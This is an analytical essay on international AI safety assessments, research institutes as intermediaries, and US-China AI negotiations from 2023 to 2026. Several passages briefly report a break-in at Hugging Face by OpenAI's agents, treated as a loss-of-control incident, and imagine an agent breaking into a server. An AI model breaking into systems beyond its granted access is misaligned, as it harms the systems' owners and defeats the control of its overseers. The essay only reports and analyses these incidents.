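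The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest throughout their terms. But it also encourages companies, as well as states and foundations, to contribute money, and only requires that the contributions be public. Readers can then see a possible conflict of interest, but they still have to decide whether it matters. Readers of the International AI Safety Report face a similar question, because part of its secretariat works inside Britain's AI Security Institute.

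The three groups also share people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the Singapore steering committee and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the International AI Safety Report, and Stephen Casper worked on both that report and the Singapore text. The overlap probably saves effort and keeps terms consistent, but, as with the overlapping dialogues, it makes agreement among the three weaker evidence than it appears.

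### Recording disagreement

Scientists disagree most about what AI systems will be able to do in a few years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues therefore set out several possibilities for 2030. Progress could slow down, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems accelerate AI research. Readers with opposite expectations can all accept this passage, but it gives little help to a negotiator who has to choose one of the three to plan for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues made it more specific by adding scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

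The Singapore Consensus includes only points of broad agreement, so readers cannot see what was left out. Such agreement is possible partly because the document covers which research is worth funding, and people who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree that better tests would be useful. The document is vague when it discusses likelihood. For example, it says that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", a forecast that hardly any outcome could disprove.

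The mandate of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. According to a disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. This makes it easier for the 40 members to publish together, but a government can't tell from the disclaimer which findings the members doubt.

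Consensus can also affect definitions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He thinks the members were trying to be neutral but obscured who is accountable. He acknowledges that a sentence on page 38 of the report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The criticism still deserves attention because officials are more likely to copy a definition than that sentence.

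The panel was more careful in its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as reassuring. The press release is less restrained and says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". American officials who already distrust the panel could see such language as advocacy.

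### What competitors can work on together

The Singapore writers go furthest in identifying subjects for cooperation, which they call "areas of mutual interest". These include:

- thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable
- standards for managing risk
- some evaluations of dangerous capabilities
- some verification methods, such as hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing secrets.

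The paper argues that such work gives nobody much of a competitive advantage, while an accident or attack anywhere can harm everyone. It compares the work to the way Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, and it excludes areas that involve sensitive intellectual property. The comparison is helpful but a little generous, because Boeing and Airbus share information under regulators both must obey, and American and Chinese AI developers have no common regulator.

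The Singapore text bases this argument on a paper by Bucknall and colleagues, who rated evaluations as riskier to share than protocols. Bucknall also contributed to the Singapore text, so a negotiator should treat the list as wider support for that analysis.

In 2025 the writers divided research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. In 2026 they added a fourth, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Societal resilience covers monitoring AI use across society, responding to incidents, and protecting vulnerable infrastructure. They also published a companion report on agents with ten principles, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access it needs for its task) and "interruptibility" (being able to stop it).

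The new edition also gives more attention to open-weight models, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. It recommends that developers test such a model before release by retraining it to cause harm, and that they filter dangerous material from its training data. The Chinese government is wary of foreign pressure on open models, yet Alibaba staff contributed to the text. Their participation doesn't commit Alibaba to anything, but it suggests that Chinese experts will discuss open models when the subject is how to make them safer rather than whether to restrict them.

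### Keeping the assessment current

Between the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. A negotiator who relied on the old figure would have underestimated this length by a factor of at least three. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old figure would be roughly three to eight times too low.

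Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, conceded that one report a year was too slow and introduced shorter "Key Updates". They published two in 2025. The second, dated 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

The UN panel has been quick for a new UN body. It first met on 3 March 2026, published its preliminary report four months later and released the brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, about two months after the break-in. That speed meant releasing the brief as an "advance unedited version". The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

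### Would line-by-line approval suit AI?

The IPCC's authors write long technical chapters, which experts and governments review in several rounds. Delegates from the member governments then meet the authors and go through a short summary for policymakers line by line. Every line needs consensus, and the authors can reject wording that contradicts the chapters. A government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it as foreign propaganda in a later negotiation, an advantage that none of the AI assessments can offer.

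A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would double 12 times in seven years, an increase of more than 4,000-fold. The trend probably won't continue that steadily, but the calculation shows that such a slow schedule would be of little use for AI.

Most of the delay comes from drafting and review, which take years. The meeting where governments approve the text line by line usually takes only a week or two. They could probably approve a ten-page summary on AI every year if the experts had already written it.

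Giving governments a veto is the bigger difficulty. If the UN panel had worked by consensus among governments, the United States could have blocked any sentence about OpenAI's agents, and China any sentence about open-weight models. The members might have dropped the most important findings or spent the autumn arguing over them. The American refusal to back the second International AI Safety Report did less damage than a veto would have, because the writers could publish without American approval.

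The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise while states were still negotiating the panel's terms. Experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could amend the wording, with each change requiring a two-thirds majority. Council members could record dissent in footnotes. The council would aim to approve the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough.

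This would stop one government from blocking a report, and readers would learn more from a footnote stating the American position than they do from American absence. But it would let a large majority weaken a correct expert finding. States did not give themselves this power in the final resolution.

Governments could still usefully give a narrower form of approval, agreeing on things that change slowly, such as definitions, methods of measurement and what counts as an incident, and leaving the findings to the experts. The UN panel's brief, for instance, has its own definition of loss of control, based on whether people can still reliably steer and halt an AI system that acts by itself. If the United States and China both approved that definition, their negotiators would have one less term to argue about, and the definition would not go out of date when a new model came out.

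### Use in negotiations and laws

Climate diplomats have used the IPCC's work directly. Its first assessment, in 1990, informed the UN climate convention of 1992. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 degrees of warming, which it delivered in 2018.

The evidence for AI is much thinner. The clearest case is the UN panel's preliminary report, which was an official input to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the meeting as "informed by" the report. But delegates had only five days to read it, and the Dialogue cannot make rules. The brief on the Hugging Face incident came out the same month the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but the timing doesn't show that one led to the other.

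Other researchers have used the assessments more visibly. The Singapore Consensus takes its scope and much of its structure from the International AI Safety Report, and Qiao and colleagues cite both that report and the UN panel's. Such citations spread a common vocabulary, but they are not evidence that a government changed its position. Some jurisdictions now legally require practices that the International AI Safety Report describes, but this does not show that the report influenced them, because legislators may have had the idea first.

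A better test will come in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must consult governments and seek common understandings on the priorities for governing AI. If the panel's findings appear in the resulting text, readers will be able to trace them from the evidence to wording that governments have negotiated. The General Assembly may decide the same year whether the panel should continue.

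## How research institutes carry ideas into government policy

Research institutes often carry information, proposals and technical work between governments that do not deal with each other easily. Much of this is routine work that officials lack the time, language skills or permission to do.

Few American officials can read a Chinese technical report, so they depend on translations. The newsletter ChinAI published a translation of a November 2025 report on AI safety and security by CAICT, the state institute. Subscribers had voted for the topic, so their interests partly determined what was translated. Single terms are harder to translate, so Brookings and Tsinghua wrote their glossary. But Li notes in China Focus that there is no procedure for getting its definitions to NIST, the American standards agency. He suggests appointing people to link the unofficial dialogues with both countries'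 standards bodies.

Institutes also monitor policy for readers abroad. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, does this through its English newsletter, AI Safety in China. A week after the Beijing summit in May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarised what Chinese specialists had published about the planned talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, for example, wanted the two countries to exchange methods of testing models, but wrote that China would not let the United States define the framework alone. An American negotiator could learn of that objection before the talks. The newsletter makes clear that such views are not government policy.

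Some institute staff draft texts for their own government. Xue Lan, who runs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, chaired an advisory body to China's science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms included a call to keep AI always under human control (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

Experts can also try out a proposal before any official has adopted it. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of CISS suggested extending the US-China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Because this was not an official proposal, the Chinese government would have nothing to withdraw if Russia objected.

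A neutral host can bring in countries that a bilateral dialogue leaves out. For example, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research hosted Edelman and Xiao Qian in Geneva in 2026, where they described the Brookings-Tsinghua talks to an international audience, according to Brookings.

Finally, institutes can stay in touch when governments do not. American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI risks in the two years after May 2024. Experts kept meeting, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. The count doesn't show how many produced information that officials wanted.

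### Expertise and authority in different places

An institute with a good idea still has to find an official who understands it and can act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments.

In Washington, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models, but it cannot license a model or stop its release, and developers work with it voluntarily. It is also politically weak. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The Treasury and the National Security Agency have far more influence, but neither specialises in judging how a general-purpose model will behave.

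The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, is a partial exception. It has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, but in a Top Secret environment, so it would have trouble discussing the results with a Chinese institute.

China has a similar problem. The internet regulator, the industry, science and foreign ministries, the security services and the armed forces all have a stake in AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models. A foreign institute may therefore persuade one Chinese body without influencing the others.

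Asia Society blames the collapse of the official channel used for the May 2024 talks mainly on its reliance on diplomats and White House staff without technical expertise. But the American delegation to those talks included technical experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), though they may have had no authority over what followed.

The American and Chinese institutes are also poorly matched. Li writes that the Americans who join unofficial dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles. An American participant may therefore learn something useful but have no one in government to tell, while Chinese participants tend to be closer to their officials.

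### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese experts launched a research network at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its official English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but in the Chinese name "development" comes before "safety", and the last word means "network". Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to emphasise safety abroad and development at home.

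The founders were responding to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. In 2024, several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the national counterpart, and some set up websites that claimed the role. By combining existing bodies, the government avoided choosing between them.

The members include Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, CCID, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Lab. Unlike the others, CCID has little connection to frontier AI, but it coordinates more than 20 organisations, including China's semiconductor association, and part of it serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues think CCID may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

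CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions abroad, and it also advises the government. At the launch, its members presented a six-point initiative that would make the UN the central forum for consultation and have the world's AI safety institutes share good practice. The initiative also called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". CnAISDA does not test models itself, but CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab do.

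CnAISDA's ties to the government are unclear. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote that it was "established with government support" but did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues consider the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, a possible sponsor. In June 2025, they found no dedicated staff or budget. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* adds that CnAISDA had no secretariat or executive body.

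Canada, France and India also divided the role among existing bodies, so being a network does not in itself make CnAISDA a poor counterpart to the British or American institute. It is still hard to find a member that can carry out a promise. One candidate for joint tests, BAAI, is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it, although Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing models for weaknesses. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) also points out that China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CnAISDA does give foreigners a point of contact, which they lacked before.

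CnAISDA's influence within China is harder to judge. In July 2025, it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Singer and colleagues also point to a Politburo study session that April, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems for risk warning and emergency response. They take this as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing the Communist Party's leadership. But DeepSeek's success that January gave Chinese leaders a separate reason to consider the risks of powerful domestic models.

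The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are a clearer case of an idea crossing borders, because the original text can be compared with a Chinese version. China's AI industry alliance, which the industry ministry guides, created that version, and 17 companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

### What Concordia AI has found

Concordia AI's July 2026 report on AI safety in China counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The report, summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten. An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups.

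Monthly output nearly quadrupled in about two years. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure was a six-month average and April 2026 may have been an unusually busy month. Chinese researchers may also have published more on AI in general, in which case safety's share of their AI research would not necessarily have grown. The number of papers also does not show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba uses the results.

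Concordia also evaluates models itself, and its findings are less encouraging. In May 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, they reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so changes in the tests might explain part of the increase.

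Concordia takes part in the developments it reports on. It holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference, where Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan spoke in 2026, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first International AI Safety Report. These connections help Concordia learn things outsiders would miss, but they also give it an interest in showing that Chinese experts care about safety. Its gloomier test results suggest that this interest hasn't stopped it from publishing bad news.

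### Did the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue lead to official talks?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that unofficial talks such as those between Brookings and Tsinghua "helped lay the groundwork" for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Six months after that meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The order of these events suggests a connection but does not establish one.

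Participants differ in how much credit they claim. Ryan Hass wrote in posts of 5 April 2024, reproduced by the blog Afternoon Tea For You (2024), that the experts had been meeting to help prepare for direct talks between the governments. He and Colin Kahl had just published a paper to support the planning. Xiao and Zhu recall in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions from 2019 to 2024 progressed haltingly. Edelman says that unofficial talks can never have better access than official ones, and hopes only that they contribute better ideas than governments would otherwise have.

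The paper by Hass and Kahl cannot have led to the official talks, because Biden and Xi had already agreed to them in November 2023. Earlier rounds of the dialogue might have encouraged that decision, but there are other explanations. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes months of official preparation before the leaders met. According to CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), the leaders were also trying to stabilise relations after a troubled year, and talks on a new subject would have helped with that whatever the experts said.

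The dialogue could still have affected the agenda. In January 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, by Graham Webster and Hass, urged the governments to choose a few manageable subjects and warned that the talks could otherwise become a "ritual airing of grievances". The two delegations' agendas matched poorly in Geneva, so the officials seem not to have followed this advice, which was some of the clearest that a member of the dialogue had published.

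The subjects do not match especially well either. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the Geneva meeting as focused on military AI, which would fit a dialogue on national security. But three weeks after the meeting, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reported that the governments had agreed to discuss their domestic approaches to AI risk, especially the safety of advanced systems.

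Ideas may also reach government through personal connections. Tarun Chhabra, the White House official who helped lead the American delegation, was a fellow at Brookings before joining the government in 2021. He could easily have heard about the dialogue from former colleagues, but that doesn't show he used its ideas. Kahl moved in the opposite direction, leaving the Pentagon in 2023 before writing the paper with Hass.

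Li's main example of someone carrying research into government is Jade Leung. He says she brought ideas from cross-border research at GovAI to Britain's AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer. His endnote shows that she worked at OpenAI in between, so some of those ideas may have come from there.

The nuclear statement seems to have come more directly from official talks. AI Safety in China says the Geneva meeting led to the statement, and ChinaTalk mentions that the governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. Human control was also a common idea by then. The Biden administration had committed the United States to it in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and China's ethical norms had applied a similar principle to AI in general in 2021. According to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the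 Carnegie Endowment publicly proposed a joint commitment in February 2024, calling it "not a huge sacrifice".

The US government had therefore already accepted the principle, and the harder question is why China agreed to affirm it jointly in November 2024. The dialogue may have helped by making the subject familiar to people close to the Chinese government, though no public document shows that it did. There is little support for the stronger claim that the dialogue produced the talks or the statement.

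### The Pugwash comparison

Supporters of unofficial talks often cite the Pugwash Conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957. Historians know more about the conferences' influence than about that of more recent talks because they have had decades to interview participants and read government files, including some from Soviet archives.

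In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on distant instruments, so the US government wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government regarded them as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would need few visits. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

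Kennedy's officials wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, so it needed no black boxes. The scientists' idea had reached a head of government within three months, but the treaty did not include it.

Pugwash may have had a greater effect on missile defence. At a meeting in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would drive each side to build more missiles. Soviet participants were sceptical, and the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin still defended such systems when he met President Johnson in 1967. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty strictly limiting them. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista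 credits contacts between scientists with helping to change Soviet thinking. But the Soviet Union also had trouble making its own defences work and had reason to fear an American system, so it might have accepted limits anyway.

The comparison with AI has limits. The Pugwash scientists discussed weapons that governments owned, and some had helped build those weapons or advised government leaders. Companies own most frontier models, so after an AI expert persuades a minister, the minister may still have to persuade a developer. But some Chinese AI experts, like the Soviet scientists, are close to a small leadership. Andrew Yao, for instance, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Such an expert might affect policy more than a better-known American scientist who competes with many other advisers.

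### Risks for the intermediary

Institutes that depend on a few donors may have to drop a subject when the donors lose interest. Independent safety researchers in China are worse off. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk, described their funding as "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. He argues that this favours work inside universities and other established institutions. Foreign money is hard to send, because China's Overseas NGO Law requires a foreign non-profit to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. For a temporary project, the money has to pass through the partner's bank account. A foreign funder therefore needs the cooperation of an established Chinese institution even to support an independent researcher.

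Institutes can also lose access if they offend a government. In March 2021, during a dispute with the EU over Xinjiang, China sanctioned MERICS, a German institute that studies China, and barred its staff from entering the country. Researchers who need visas may soften their criticism to avoid the same treatment. Readers can rarely detect this, because the published text doesn't show what the author left out.

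American law creates similar difficulties. Singer and colleagues describe proposed legislation that would restrict AI research with China. The Entity List does not ban conversation with listed bodies such as BAAI, but a cautious university lawyer may advise staff to avoid them altogether.

The optimism that Kimmel found among participants in unofficial talks is also a risk. A minister who relies on an institute's account of a friendly meeting could enter formal talks expecting too much from the other side.

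### Evidence that would show influence

A proposal that precedes a policy is weak evidence of influence, especially if many people made the same proposal. The black boxes and the nuclear statement are examples of how one of the stronger kinds of evidence can be present without another.

| Evidence | Black boxes, 1962–63 | Nuclear statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial experts proposed something distinctive | Yes, sealed automatic stations | No, the principle was already common |
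| A government changed its position soon afterwards | Yes, with Khrushchev's offer | China joined a statement, for unknown reasons |
| Records connect the change to the experts | Historians can trace the route in part | None public |
| The final agreement contains the idea | No | Yes |

The most useful missing evidence would be an internal memo from 2023 or 2024 in which an official cites the dialogue as a reason for a decision. Testimony from officials who took no part in the dialogue would also help, particularly if they could name an option they had rejected until the experts changed their minds. The public can request the Biden White House's records from January 2030, although some will stay secret longer. Comparable Chinese files may never become available, since the foreign ministry has closed most of its archive to researchers.

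*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) lists the incident channel of September 2026 among the results of Xi's visit to Washington. Kyle Chan of Brookings had proposed an emergency channel in February, and Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong had each called for communication about AI incidents in May. Here too, with so many proposals, the agreement doesn't show whose advice the governments took, if anyone's. It would be stronger evidence of influence if they later adopted an unusual detail from one proposal, such as its definition of an incident or its deadline for a reply. Institutes can make that easier to check by publishing dated drafts once the talks are over.

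## Negotiating between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments dealt with AI at seven main meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. Their presidents held five of them, with AI as one item on a long agenda. Only the talks in Geneva in May 2024 were about AI alone.

| Meeting | Who led | Published result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 Nov 2023 | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Geneva talks six months later |
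| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry | Separate summaries, no joint text | No second round |
| Lima, 16 Nov 2024 | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden left office two months later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Chinese announcement of a new AI dialogue | Consultations in September |
| New York, 20 Sept 2026 | Bessent and Greer; He Lifeng | A Chinese report that they had discussed AI | The Washington texts |
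| Washington, 23–25 Sept 2026 | Trump and Xi | Parallel texts on a dialogue and an incident channel | A further exchange due in November |
| Shenzhen, 19 Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi | No common text; an American account of an understanding on military AI | A meeting in Miami due in mid-December |

### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, during the 2023 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Biden mainly wanted to restore contact between the two militaries and get Chinese help against fentanyl. Xi wanted steadier relations and complained about American export controls. They agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. A newspaper had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but neither government announced one.

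In Geneva, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares their separate summaries. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans also said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to the controls on AI chips.

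Singer contrasts American technical experts with Chinese foreign policy specialists. The contrast reflects what the two sides wanted but simplifies who was there. China's science and industry ministries, planning agency and internet regulator also took part, in supporting roles.

The delegations' instructions probably mattered more than their qualifications. American officials had said before the meeting that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, so they had nothing to offer when the Chinese delegation brought up chips. Yang's department managed relations with the United States and had no authority over how Chinese developers test their models.

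The governments also disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Geopolitechs compares the Chinese approach to earlier climate talks, which were partly technical and partly a way to steady the overall relationship. By that standard, a polite meeting was a modest success, but it achieved very little as the specialised channel for managing risks that the Americans wanted. The Americans also declined to endorse China's view that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. The governments later agreed to a second round but did not hold it under Biden.

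### The nuclear statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this statement. The presidents also called for a prudent approach to military AI in general.

The timing is surprising because China had suspended arms control talks four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two presidents were probably able to agree on a principle while those talks were still suspended partly because the statement required little of either country. Neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles.

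The statement also allows AI a large role. An AI system could analyse radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little choice but to trust it. The presidents set no rules for any of those steps and no way to check compliance. Asia Society wrote in June 2026 that the statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

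Little followed, because Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel and the State Department post that helped run it both ended with the change of administration.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the subject. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing wanted to prolong the truce in the trade war and prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue suited that aim because it gave the Americans another reason to keep relations calm.

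American aims were less settled. Bessent, whose stated concern was non-state actors, expected the two countries to set up a protocol on best practices. Trump told Fox News that he had discussed guardrails with Xi but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". He added that he did want some.

The two governments also announced the result differently. On 17 May, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, which the White House had still not formally announced, according to Geopolitechs. In June, Asia Society took the continued American silence as a sign that the two governments were not equally ready for talks.

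Officials then took four months to meet. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times expected them to cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage.

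### New York and Washington, September 2026

The September consultations took place in New York as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American team with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence on AI and mentions no AI agency or technical expert on either side. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

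Xi began his state visit to Washington three days later. Neither government had recently sounded eager to limit AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media had dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. But *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's summary of the White House talks, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump remained reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead.

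The visit produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The governments also extended the trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the armed forces carry out the memorandum, it may do more than the AI dialogue to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from starting a conflict.

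### The two September texts

Each government published its own version of the AI agreement.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
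| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The versions are so similar that officials almost certainly worked from a shared draft. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments seem to have counted the New York talks as the first. The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while the State Council described an agreement to create it. The difference between "by" and "in" November matters only if the meeting did not happen.

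According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders themselves had agreed on the term "super intelligence", which the State Council did not use. Either the Chinese accepted the term in conversation and then ignored it, or the White House overstated what they had accepted. The term has little direct effect on policy, but the discrepancy is a warning about harder subjects, because the governments gave different accounts of a promise that was easy to keep and that anyone could check the next day.

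The mismatch could also cause practical trouble. A Chinese duty officer who received a warning of an "SI incident" might think the Americans had lost control of an AI system that surpasses humans, when they meant that an ordinary agent had broken into a server. Negotiators could prevent this with one sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing.

Neither government named a lead agency, set an agenda or gave any date after November. Berkowitz points out that they also did not define what would count as an incident.

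### What each side reported from Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

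Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. They had about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and subjects such as farm exports, Iran and Taiwan competed with AI for it. Three accounts of what they said about AI differ considerably:

- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website, has Xi calling for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the words as Xi's own view rather than a joint position.
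- Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That day he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.
- Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

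The White House does not appear to have published any text confirming Bessent's account. Udinmwen noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Bessent's shift from "any" military decisions to "major" actions could let drones choose their own targets. The first wording would require a person to be involved in each choice. Under the second, or his later version in AsiaOne that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", armed forces could keep the promise by having a general approve the start of a campaign, then leave the choice of targets to the drones.

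"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each strike but hardly controls it. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima statement but has much less official backing. Both governments published the Lima sentence, whereas Beijing has never published the one Bessent described.

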